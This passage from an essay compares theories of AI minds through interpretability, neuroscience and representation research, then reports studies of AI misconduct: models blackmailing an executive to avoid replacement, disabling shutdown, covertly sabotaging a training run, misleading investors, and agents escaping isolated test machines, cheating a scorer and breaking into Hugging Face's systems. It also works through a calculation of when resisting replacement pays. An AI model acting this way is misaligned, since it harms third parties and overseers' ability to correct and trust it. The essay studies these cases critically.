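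### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it write a second line to rhyme. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it began writing that line. The researchers had expected it to improvise and look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

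To test whether these features affected what the model wrote, the researchers suppressed the one for "rabbit", and the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". In 25 other poems, they activated a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. In a poem about moonlight, it replaced a line about the peaceful night with "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit."

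TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* presents this as evidence against the belief that language models are just sophisticated autocomplete. It counts against the idea that a system that produces one word at a time can't take later words into account. It fits better with more careful versions of the view that models find patterns, because poets plan their rhymes and a good statistical model of verse would have to reflect that. Still, the model seems to have learned to do some planning itself, rather than only reproduce the results of planning.

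Many people write verse in roughly this way, picking a rhyme and then finding a way to reach it. The verse result is therefore evidence that the model's procedure resembles a person's, while the addition result in the same model is evidence against it.

The researchers found a third kind of case when they asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with those for capitals to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A person might reason through the same steps. The model also had a more direct association between Dallas and Austin, as people who know Texas well probably do.

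The researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. They got satisfying results on about a quarter of the prompts they tried and chose their examples from those, so the examples may make the model look more human than it is.

### Comparisons with human brains

Researchers also compare a model's activity with people's brain activity. Volunteers read or listen to sentences while a scanner or electrodes record their brain activity, and the model receives the same sentences. Researchers use some of the sentences to find a formula that predicts the brain activity from the model's activity, then test the formula on the rest.

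In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 language models in this way. In some recordings, the best model predicted nearly all the variation that wasn't noise. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain activity better.

Brains seem to predict words too. In 2022 Ariel Goldstein and colleagues reported on nine people with epilepsy who had listened to a half-hour podcast with electrodes in their brains. Their brain activity carried information about a word before the speaker began to say it. In 2024 Greta Tuckute and colleagues used a language model to choose new sentences that should strongly activate or suppress the brain's language areas, and the sentences had those effects in new volunteers.

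This is good evidence that models and brains carry some of the same information about sentences, but they could use it differently. If long sentences caused more activity in both, you could partly predict one from the other, even if they processed the sentences in different ways. Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth found that a network that translates between English and German could predict brain activity about as well as one that predicts the next word. Presumably the volunteers weren't translating into German, so a good match doesn't show that the brain is doing the model's task.

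Some of the high scores also resulted from how studies split their data. Brain activity changes slowly, so recordings from neighbouring moments look alike. Many studies divided neighbouring moments at random between the data for finding the formula and the data for testing it. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues showed that, with data split this way, a formula based only on how close together the moments were did better than the language models.

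*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) also notes that models contain so many numbers that a formula using them can fit brain recordings well even if the model is not brain-like. It adds that which model looks most like a brain can depend on how researchers measure similarity.

### Whether networks converge on the same representations

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks improve, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if they learn from different data. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, so a network that learns enough from either should arrive at a similar model of that world. If the hypothesis is right, AI systems might share many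 of our concepts simply because those concepts fit the world, which would weaken the view that AI systems are alien minds.

Huh and colleagues tested the idea by giving photographs to vision networks and their captions to language models. Each network represents an item as a long list of numbers, so you can find which other items are closest to it. Suppose the photographs closest to one of a beagle show other dogs. If the vision network and the language model agree, the captions closest to the beagle's caption should belong to those same photographs.

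Better language models agreed more with vision networks. But the highest score was only about 0.16, on a scale where 1 means that all the neighbours match, and Huh and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear whether this was a lot. It is well above chance, since unrelated networks would score about 0.01 (10/1,023) with 1,024 photographs and ten neighbours for each.

Other measures compare the overall arrangement of items instead of just their neighbours, and Gröger and colleagues found that these can be badly misleading. One reason is the width of the networks, meaning how many numbers they use to represent each item. A large network may use thousands, often more than there are items in the test. With that many numbers, some patterns will match by luck. For many common measures, the score that unrelated networks would get grows roughly in proportion to

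$$\frac{d}{n}$$

where $d$ is the width and $n$ is the number of items. A wider network can therefore look more similar to other networks even if it has nothing in common with them.

Depth causes a similar problem. Researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304. If the scores were pure chance and followed a bell curve, the best of 144 would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 2,304 about 3.5. (Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real effect is smaller.)

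Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the photographs. Any similarity that remained was due to chance. They repeated the shuffle many times and counted a real score only if it was higher than nearly all the shuffled ones. When the real score was the highest among many pairs of layers, they compared it with the highest score from each shuffle.

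After this correction, most of the convergence in overall arrangement disappeared. The networks still overlapped substantially in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were. Two networks might place the same dogs around the beagle, for example, but one might pack them tightly while the other spreads them out. Gröger and colleagues call this more modest claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

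*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures like these can't show what a network represents, because they detect only correlations. Philosophers call one form of this difficulty the disjunction problem. Suppose part of a network becomes active for pictures of horses, and also for pictures of cows on a dark night. It might represent horses and sometimes make mistakes, or it might represent "horse or cow in the dark" and never make any. To tell which, researchers need to know what the network uses the activity for.

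The agreement about neighbours still shows that networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text group many things alike. It is weaker evidence that the nature of the world makes every intelligent system group them this way. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, so the groupings may match partly because both kinds of network learned from what people choose to notice.

### Concepts that people don't have

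Different networks could also learn the same concept even if no human has it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) suggests that language models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, and calls these xeno-representations, from the Greek word for "foreign".

A candidate for a concept that people lack would be something in a model that is active for a deceptive promise, a piece of music that avoids the chord listeners expect, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late step that changes a program's result. People might describe all of these as surprises, but the model could be tracking something more exact that the four cases share. An idea doesn't qualify just because it is unfamiliar or a language has no word for it. People can understand a centaur because they know what humans and horses are, and English speakers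 can easily see the difference between light and dark blue, even though Russian has separate basic words for them and English doesn't.

The argument that there is room for such concepts is based on counting. Any set of a network's possible internal states is a property, such as the set of states in which the model is about to refuse a request. If there are infinitely many states, a theorem by Georg Cantor shows that there are more sets of states than finite descriptions, so some properties have no finite description. Real networks have a finite number of states, $N$, but they still have $2^N$ properties.

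Even a tiny system has far more properties than there are short descriptions. Ten units that can each be on or off have 1,024 states and, if each set of states counts as a property, 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, or about 10³⁰⁸. Twenty-six letters and a space can form only about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 characters, most of them gibberish.

But ten light switches also have 1,024 states and 10³⁰⁸ properties, and nobody thinks light switches have concepts beyond human understanding. Nearly all of these properties are arbitrary collections of states that make no difference to anything. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and count a property as a representation only if it reliably tracks something and affects what the model does. They say only experiments can show whether trained models have representations that people can't understand.

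They propose looking for something in a model that researchers can find repeatedly, that changes the model's behaviour when they alter it, and that resists every attempt at a stable description. They also suggest that interpretability research keeps finding familiar concepts because most methods start from a human concept, such as refusal or deception, and look for it in the model. Researchers found persona vectors this way, by starting with a trait they could already name.

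The criticism of these methods is fair, but it is hard to tell a concept that people can't have from one they haven't thought of yet. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game. They showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated the concepts, and all four then did better on similar positions. The concepts were apparently new to some of the world's best players, who could still learn to use them. Pierucci and colleagues would therefore not count them as xeno-representations.

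### What single neurons do

Interpretability researchers have also had to revise their idea of what is understandable. For years, most of them thought that a typical neuron, one of a network's individual calculating units, mixed unrelated concepts. The best-known example was a neuron in a 2014 Google image model that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that a network with too few neurons packs several concepts into each one.

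In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata rejects this explanation, which he had helped develop. He now thinks the neuron responds to V shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he later clarified that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

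Cammarata has found something similar in language models. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and he looks at each direction, or "pole", separately. He estimates that about 90% of the poles in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Some jobs seem to start simple and then broaden. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

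thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes more of Cammarata's examples. One neuron tracks the sense of righteousness people feel when a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative. Another responded mostly to "pr" but also to strings of encoded web addresses, which looked like an arbitrary mixture until Cammarata decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them.

Two studies from November 2026 support the general idea. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to help write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given only a neuron's description, a separate model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The study also found that some neurons do have several unrelated functions.

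Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron is active for two otherwise unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and it makes the model more likely to write "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

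There are several reasons not to conclude that researchers now understand language models. In 2023 Cammarata and colleagues could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, but thezvi points out that this figure isn't directly comparable with the later 90%. In a new sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons, Cammarata judges that about 70% have one main meaning, which is still a large improvement. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata is too generous about what counts as a single meaning, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

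The number of neurons is a problem too. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in their model at each step and raise its prediction error by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit to 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Even if only 2% of poles were unexplained, a network with a million neurons would have 40,000 unexplained poles.

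These findings make it less likely that networks are full of concepts people can't understand, though some of the unexplained poles may represent such concepts. They are much weaker evidence about whether networks follow human procedures. Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying how birds fly by looking only at feathers. In the addition example, each feature has a simple description, such as "the sum ends in 5", but the network combines the features in a way that schools don't teach. In discussing safety, Nanda similarly notes that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks.

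### Fair comparisons between people and machines

Differences between people and machines can also come from the way researchers test them. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone addressed this problem using a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows or can do, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. Someone who knows a song well may sing it badly with a sore throat. Firestone argued that researchers should test people and machines under the same constraints before concluding that a difference in performance reflects a difference in competence.

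Firestone's own work with Zhenglong Zhou provides an example. Image classifiers sometimes confidently label a pattern that looks meaningless to people as an everyday object. But the classifiers had to choose from a fixed list of objects, which didn't include "meaningless pattern". When Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess which of several such labels a machine would choose, nearly all of them picked the classifier's label more often than chance would predict. People could apparently see some of the same resemblances, but they would normally also say that the picture wasn't really of that object.

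The philosopher Cameron Buckner warns against comparing machines with an idealised human. He calls this "anthropofabulation" because it takes humans as the standard and makes up how good they are. Critics often complain that neural networks can't reliably explain how they reach their decisions. Claude's story about carrying the 1 fits this complaint, but people also misreport how they make decisions. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers choosing the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right, yet none of them gave its position as a reason.

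A system's false explanation of how it reached an answer isn't enough to show that it is unlike a human. The human case is still different, though. A person who says they carried the 1 often did, because school taught them the method and the description together.

Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two mistakes people make when they treat human thinking as the standard. One is to assume that when a language model fails a test, it must lack the ability the test is meant to measure. Their examples include research on sentences with clauses inside other clauses, such as "The keys that the man near the cars holds are rusty". Language models had done worse than people at matching the verb to the right noun in more complicated sentences of this kind. But only the people had received instructions and practice. When Andrew Lampinen gave a model a few examples first, it did better than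 the people had.

Excusing every failure this way would be just as unfair. Anyone who blames a failure on an irrelevant difficulty should be able to test that difficulty separately. McCoy and colleagues did this for GPT-4's failures at letter puzzles by checking that it could spell.

The other mistake Millière and Rathkopf describe is to deny that a model has an ability because it uses a different procedure from people. For example, a person who works out 36 + 59 by adding 60 and taking away 1 can add, even though they don't carry, so we shouldn't conclude that Claude can't add just because it doesn't carry. A better test is how reliably Claude's procedure works on other numbers, including much longer ones.

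## What each view predicts about an AI's goals, and what tests have found

Claude's unusual way of adding does no harm if the sums are right, but an unusual goal could do a lot of harm, and people might not notice it until they interfered with it. Researchers have therefore tested what AI agents do when they learn that people are about to replace them. The four views suggest different predictions about how the agents will act and what would change their behaviour.

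| View | What the agent would do | What should make a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Smarter-human picture | Resist out of fear or resentment | Reassurance, but not a successor with the same task |
| Alien-mind view | Resist if staying in operation serves its goal, whatever the goal is | A successor that would serve the goal equally well, or poor odds of success |
| Human-character view | Whatever the Assistant would do in a story like this one | A different name for the AI, or new stories about AIs in its training |
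| Pattern-finding view | Continue the text in a familiar way, or make a mistake | Small changes in wording, or just running the test again |

These predictions overlap. A character in a story may act frightened, and a human-like agent can be as coldly calculating as an alien one. A single act of resistance is therefore weak evidence for any one view, and the most useful experiments change one part of the situation at a time.

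### Whether people are projecting their own ambition

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued that fear of power-hungry machines comes from our own evolution. They define intelligence as the ability to gain and use knowledge to pursue a goal, and say it doesn't determine what the goal is. Natural selection gave animals the goal of surviving. Our primate ancestors also used intelligence to dominate one another, so we tend to assume that intelligence and dominance go together. We might not assume this if we had descended from elephants, because female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, though males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. AI systems never had to survive, so Zador and LeCun see no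 reason for them to have a survival instinct. The psychologist Steven Pinker has similarly complained that stories of AI takeover give machines the psychology of a domineering man.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who expects a real Skynet. But Zador and LeCun find it reassuring that intelligence can serve any goal only because they assume people will set the goals. The orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals in the same way, and its defenders find that alarming. The argument also fits language models less well than it fit the systems of 2019, because training on human writing could give language models something that looks like a survival instinct.

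### Why almost any goal could make survival useful

Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already given a reason to expect an AI to preserve itself even without an instinct to do so. A chess program defends its king because it can't win without one, which requires no fear of death. An agent that wants to cure a disease or make paperclips can usually do more toward that goal while it is running. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources.

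A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose an agent cares only about whether a certain report gets finished. The chance is 90% if the agent stays in operation and 60% if a successor with other priorities takes over. If the agent tries to block the replacement and fails, its angry managers will probably cancel the project, which leaves a chance of 20%. With $s$ as the probability that blocking works, the agent does better by resisting if:

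$$0.9s + 0.2(1-s) > 0.6$$

This is true when $s$ is above about 57%. The agent's survival has no value of its own in the calculation. If the successor were equally likely to finish the report, the right-hand side would be 0.9, and the agent would have no reason to resist, no matter how easy resisting was.

The argument therefore does not assume that machines have human drives. In an online debate about the *Scientific American* essay, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave LeCun the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If a person might switch the robot off and it can disable that person first, its best plan for getting the coffee includes disabling them. LeCun replied that competent designers would correct the robot's objective once they saw such behaviour.

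Instrumental convergence does make other assumptions. The agent has to care about an outcome beyond its current step and choose its actions by their effect on that outcome. It has to believe that it would do better than its successor at achieving that outcome. And it can't have another aim that matters more to it, such as obeying its users. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) add in *The Hot Mess of AI* that a language model has to be trained to act like an optimiser, and may not do so consistently over a long task.

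In 2021 Alex Turner and colleagues proved that, in certain simplified environments, keeping options open is the best strategy for most goals. If shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on lets an agent choose among nine others, the agent must stay on to reach nine of the ten outcomes it might like best. But developers don't pick goals at random, so what is true of most possible goals may not be true of the ones that training produces.

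Agents already do a harmless version of this. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that a coding agent may download a software library it needs for its task, even though nobody told it to. So language models can pursue means that their users didn't specify. Experiments can test whether they would treat their own survival as one of those means.

### The blackmail experiments

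In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. In its best-known scenario, a model works as an email agent at a fictional company, usually with instructions to pursue some goal for the firm. It learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace it that afternoon. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) recounts that several models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive stopped the shutdown. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) gives blackmail rates of 79% to 96%, but those are for the five models in Anthropic's headline chart, and some of the others resorted to blackmail much less often.

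Anthropic's researchers also varied the models' reasons for acting. When nobody planned to replace the models and the company's plans suited their goal, they behaved well. When only the goal was threatened, some models leaked confidential documents to a competitor, as instrumental convergence would predict. But models also blackmailed the executive when their planned replacement would pursue the same goal. An agent that cared only about the goal would have no reason to do this, unless it doubted what it had read about the replacement. This result fits the smarter-human picture and the human-character view better than it fits instrumental convergence.

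Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This makes it less likely that the model was just doing what the test seemed to call for. It doesn't rule out that the model was imitating a story, because characters in thrillers also treat their situation as real.

*Hofstadter-Mobius Loops* also describes a later experiment with ten models, in which an outside channel for raising concerns cut blackmail from 38.73% to 1.21%. This is encouraging for anyone deploying agents, but it does little to separate the views. A system with humanlike fear and one that coldly calculates how to reach its goals could both prefer reporting a concern to blackmail, and a model that is continuing a story is less likely to write blackmail into it if the main character can report a concern.

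### The comparison with talking apes

Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, think that research on AI "scheming" resembles earlier attempts to teach apes language. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that an AI's developers don't want. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee named Washoe and taught her 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which people took as a sign of real language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded sessions with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a series of repeated requests for an orange.

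Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in many studies of scheming, including a reliance on anecdotes, missing controls, unclear theories and language that assumes intentions. According to a widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing. In another study, the definition of cheating at chess was broad enough to include unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones.

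They also object that some alarming results depend mostly on the cover story. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert, learns that another is better, and wavers between them. Nobody would see this as a threat to humanity, but many scheming experiments have the same structure. In one series of tests, researchers gave models maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models disabled the shutdown. A model instructed both to finish the problems and to shut down may simply be choosing between the two instructions. The dessert comparison is weaker in cases where researchers explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown and the model still prevented it.

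Some of these criticisms apply less to the blackmail study, which counted results across many runs and had a control condition in which the models behaved well. But the researchers acknowledged that they had closed off less harmful options, put the models under strong pressure, and seen nothing similar in real use. The rates are therefore very weak evidence of how often an ordinary office assistant would blackmail anyone.

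The dessert comparison also overlooks that developers train assistants to treat harming people as very different from recommending a pudding, so it matters if a model under pressure treats both as options. Summerfield and colleagues compare the model to an actor, who can play a gangster without being one. This is a fair warning against reading the model's "true" desires into a scenario. But playing the part has real effects, as it does with a helpful assistant, because an agent with a working email account would send the threat.

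### Whether the models were continuing a story

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) later considered three explanations for Claude's blackmail: post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, Claude had generalised badly from other parts of its training, or its safety training had a gap. They now favour the third. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, with no examples of an agent using tools. They think Claude took the prompt in the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs in such stories behave.

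The researchers tested this in several ways. In a related scenario where the agent can sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. They also trained a base model on stories about well-behaved AIs, none of them aimed at blackmail or similar tests, and the finished model misbehaved less. When they used a larger set of stories and added documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

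Training on examples of good behaviour alone worked less well. Across three scenarios (blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime), Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average. After the researchers trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down very similar temptations, the rate fell only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which Claude advised users facing dilemmas of their own reduced misbehaviour as much as training on a set of temptation examples 28 times as large.

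This is the best evidence that the blackmail came from a character or a story. After the training, the model still faced replacement, had the same goal and could still use the affair, so those incentives alone don't explain why stories about other AIs should help. But the result doesn't prove what caused the blackmail, because the stories may have given the model new values that outweighed its existing reasons for resisting.

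Kutasov and colleagues changed only the prompt, so their result with the names avoids this problem. The human-character view would predict this result if the safety training had shaped a character called Claude. Defenders of the alien-mind view could say that the result supports them too, because the model had apparently tied some of its good behaviour to a name. A decent person working under another name would still know that sabotaging cancer research was wrong.

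### What newer models do

According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the original test, meaning none of them misbehaved. For some of these models, this is weak evidence of better goals, because Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. In very different situations, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5, which hadn't had that training.

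Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, therefore looked for new failures. In one scenario, a model is the main research agent on a project at an AI company. The project lead has ordered a training run that the agent believes would stop another model from withdrawing its consent. The agent has objected twice, and the lead has restricted its right to post. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work in 11 runs, and interfered but told the team in eight more. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never did, but most of those ten sometimes blocked or altered the run without permission and told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 runs and Grok 4.3 in three.

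Gemini behaved here like an employee with a strong conscience and poor judgement about how to act on it. It wasn't protecting itself, so neither fear of death nor calculated survival explains much. The scenario encouraged this behaviour, because the prompt described Gemini as the project's unofficial technical lead and the messages it read included its own earlier objections. The researchers developed the scenario by searching for failures, particularly in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so the results can't be used to rank the models. Twenty runs are also too few to show that a model is safe, since one that never sabotages the work in 20 runs could still do so up to about 16% of the time.

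Gemini wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, too small a difference to show that suspicion caused the sabotage. Yet of all the models, Gemini most often suspected a test and most often acted in secret. Lynch and colleagues can't rule out that it did both because it recognised that the scenario was staged.

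The results of another scenario are harder to explain by any stable goal, because the same model behaved differently on the same kind of task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of a company founder who is hiding a payment to himself from his investors. In one run it sent the investors misleading notices and removed the payment from a file. In another it recognised the problem and refused to send the notices. In a third it sent them, found stronger evidence of fraud, and then warned the investors, against the founder's orders.

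### Coherent and random failures

*The Hot Mess of AI* offers a way to measure such inconsistency. If you run a model many times on one task, you can divide its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose an agent should order 100 boxes. If it always orders 120, the bias is 20, the squared bias is 400 and the variance is zero. If it orders 80 half the time and 120 the other half, the bias is zero and the variance is 400. The total error, which is squared bias plus variance, is 400 in both cases, but only the first agent looks as if it wants more boxes. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

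The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Longer attempts were more incoherent even when the researchers compared attempts at the same question, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about as incoherent or more so on the hardest ones.

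The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

These findings support the prediction of mere error and count against the idea of a superintelligence patiently pursuing one strange goal. They also partly support the pattern-finding view, whose proponents doubt that language models are optimisers. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than a plot. But the tasks they used had right answers that the training had aimed at. The researchers warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, capable models could consistently pursue it, and most of their error would then be bias.

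The measure also has a limitation when the failure is a single harmful act. Score each run as 1 if the model blackmails someone and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose it does so with probability $p$. The right answer is 0, so the squared bias is $p^2$, the variance is $p(1-p)$ and the total error is $p$. The error-incoherence is therefore:

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{p} = 1-p$$

A model that blackmails in 96% of runs scores 0.04 for incoherence, and one that blackmails in 5% of runs scores 0.95. This measure counts rare misconduct as incoherent even if the model plans it carefully every time. Varied behaviour can also serve one aim, as when a burglar tries a different window at each house. To tell whether an agent has a stable goal, researchers also need to see what it does over a long period when things go wrong.

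### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work alone on isolated computers, but many found a way to exchange messages, got access to the internet and broke into the systems of the hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent staff to OpenAI to study the records with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model.

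Nobody had written a story to provoke this, so Summerfield's complaint about contrived scenarios applies much less. The circumstances were still unusual, because the agents were doing hacking exercises with reduced safeguards, and some exercises were impossible. There were 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

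The agents mainly wanted to pass the test. They had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had got them. The scorer made no such check. METR had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack when it was busiest, and an agent could have several reasons. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 were interested in passwords or computing resources that the group could share. OpenAI says that the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

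This supports instrumental convergence better than any of the staged tests. Agents given a narrow task looked for access and resources that might be useful, and some stopped thinking about their own task. But training offers a simpler explanation for part of this behavior. OpenAI found that one of the model's training runs had rewarded attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems, and that these attempts had become more common during the run. An agent could learn that habit without working out that power is useful for almost any goal.

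The agents were much less concerned about their own survival. When the group needed volunteers for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks or end their runs, a number of agents agreed. One noted a gut reluctance to throw away its remaining budget, then decided that fairness to the others required volunteering. Many of the volunteers thought they had already spoiled their own chances, so they had little to lose. Still, agents regularly shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and METR noticed none trying to benefit from others' work without contributing. This is hard to reconcile with each agent having a separate, self-interested goal. It looks more like comradeship, as the human-character view might predict, though OpenAI suspects that the communication came from training in which agents worked together.

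The agents in the incident were only partly coordinated. They divided up the work, appointed coordinators and kept going for days, but they also overwrote one another's files, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging many separate answers reduces variance, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. The mistakes on the message board weren't independent, because one wrong belief about the scorer spread through the group and hundreds of agents based their work on it.

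The agents did keep the rule against manipulating people that Pachocki mentions. METR describes one case in which an agent found that it could email a researcher to request access to a private dataset, and asked the board for permission. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first one obeyed. Both were working with a group that was breaking into computers it had no right to use. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few limited what they did or stayed out of it, but most carried on. One reasoned that the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part.

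This supports Pachocki's version of the alien-mind view, but people also set odd limits on their own dishonesty. For example, someone who pads their expenses may refuse to lie to a colleague's face. The agents didn't hold firmly to their limit either, since some gave malicious files harmless descriptions that a person at Hugging Face might have read.

The lack of whistleblowers is less like human behavior. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did. If 700 employees broke into another company's systems, you would expect at least one to tell somebody. Some agents saw no easy way to report the problem, though they didn't look for one. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, so their decisions not to report may have been far from independent.

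## How the choice of view changes trust, training and oversight

People's beliefs about what an AI system is affect what they leave unchecked. This applies to the developers who train and monitor these systems and to the far larger number of people who ask a chatbot for advice. For example, someone who expects AI agents to report one another's wrongdoing, as employees might, will see less need to monitor them.

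### The ELIZA effect

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described a chatbot called ELIZA that imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for key words in what a person typed and rearranged the sentence into a reply. When someone typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, ELIZA, which had no information about boyfriends, answered, "Your boyfriend made you come here?" *Weizenbaum's Secretary* quotes his account of his secretary trying the program. She had watched him work on it for a long time and knew it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room.

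The ELIZA effect is the tendency to read more understanding or feeling into a program than its workings justify. Smithsonian magazine quotes Weizenbaum's later remark that very short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking" in normal people. That may be unfair to the secretary, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary, without thinking that the diary understands them. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam has said he missed how much the secretary needed an outlet for her feelings. The sociologist Sherry Turkle noticed that many users helped keep the illusion going by avoiding questions that would confuse ELIZA. People can evidently respond to a program as if it understood them without quite believing that it does.

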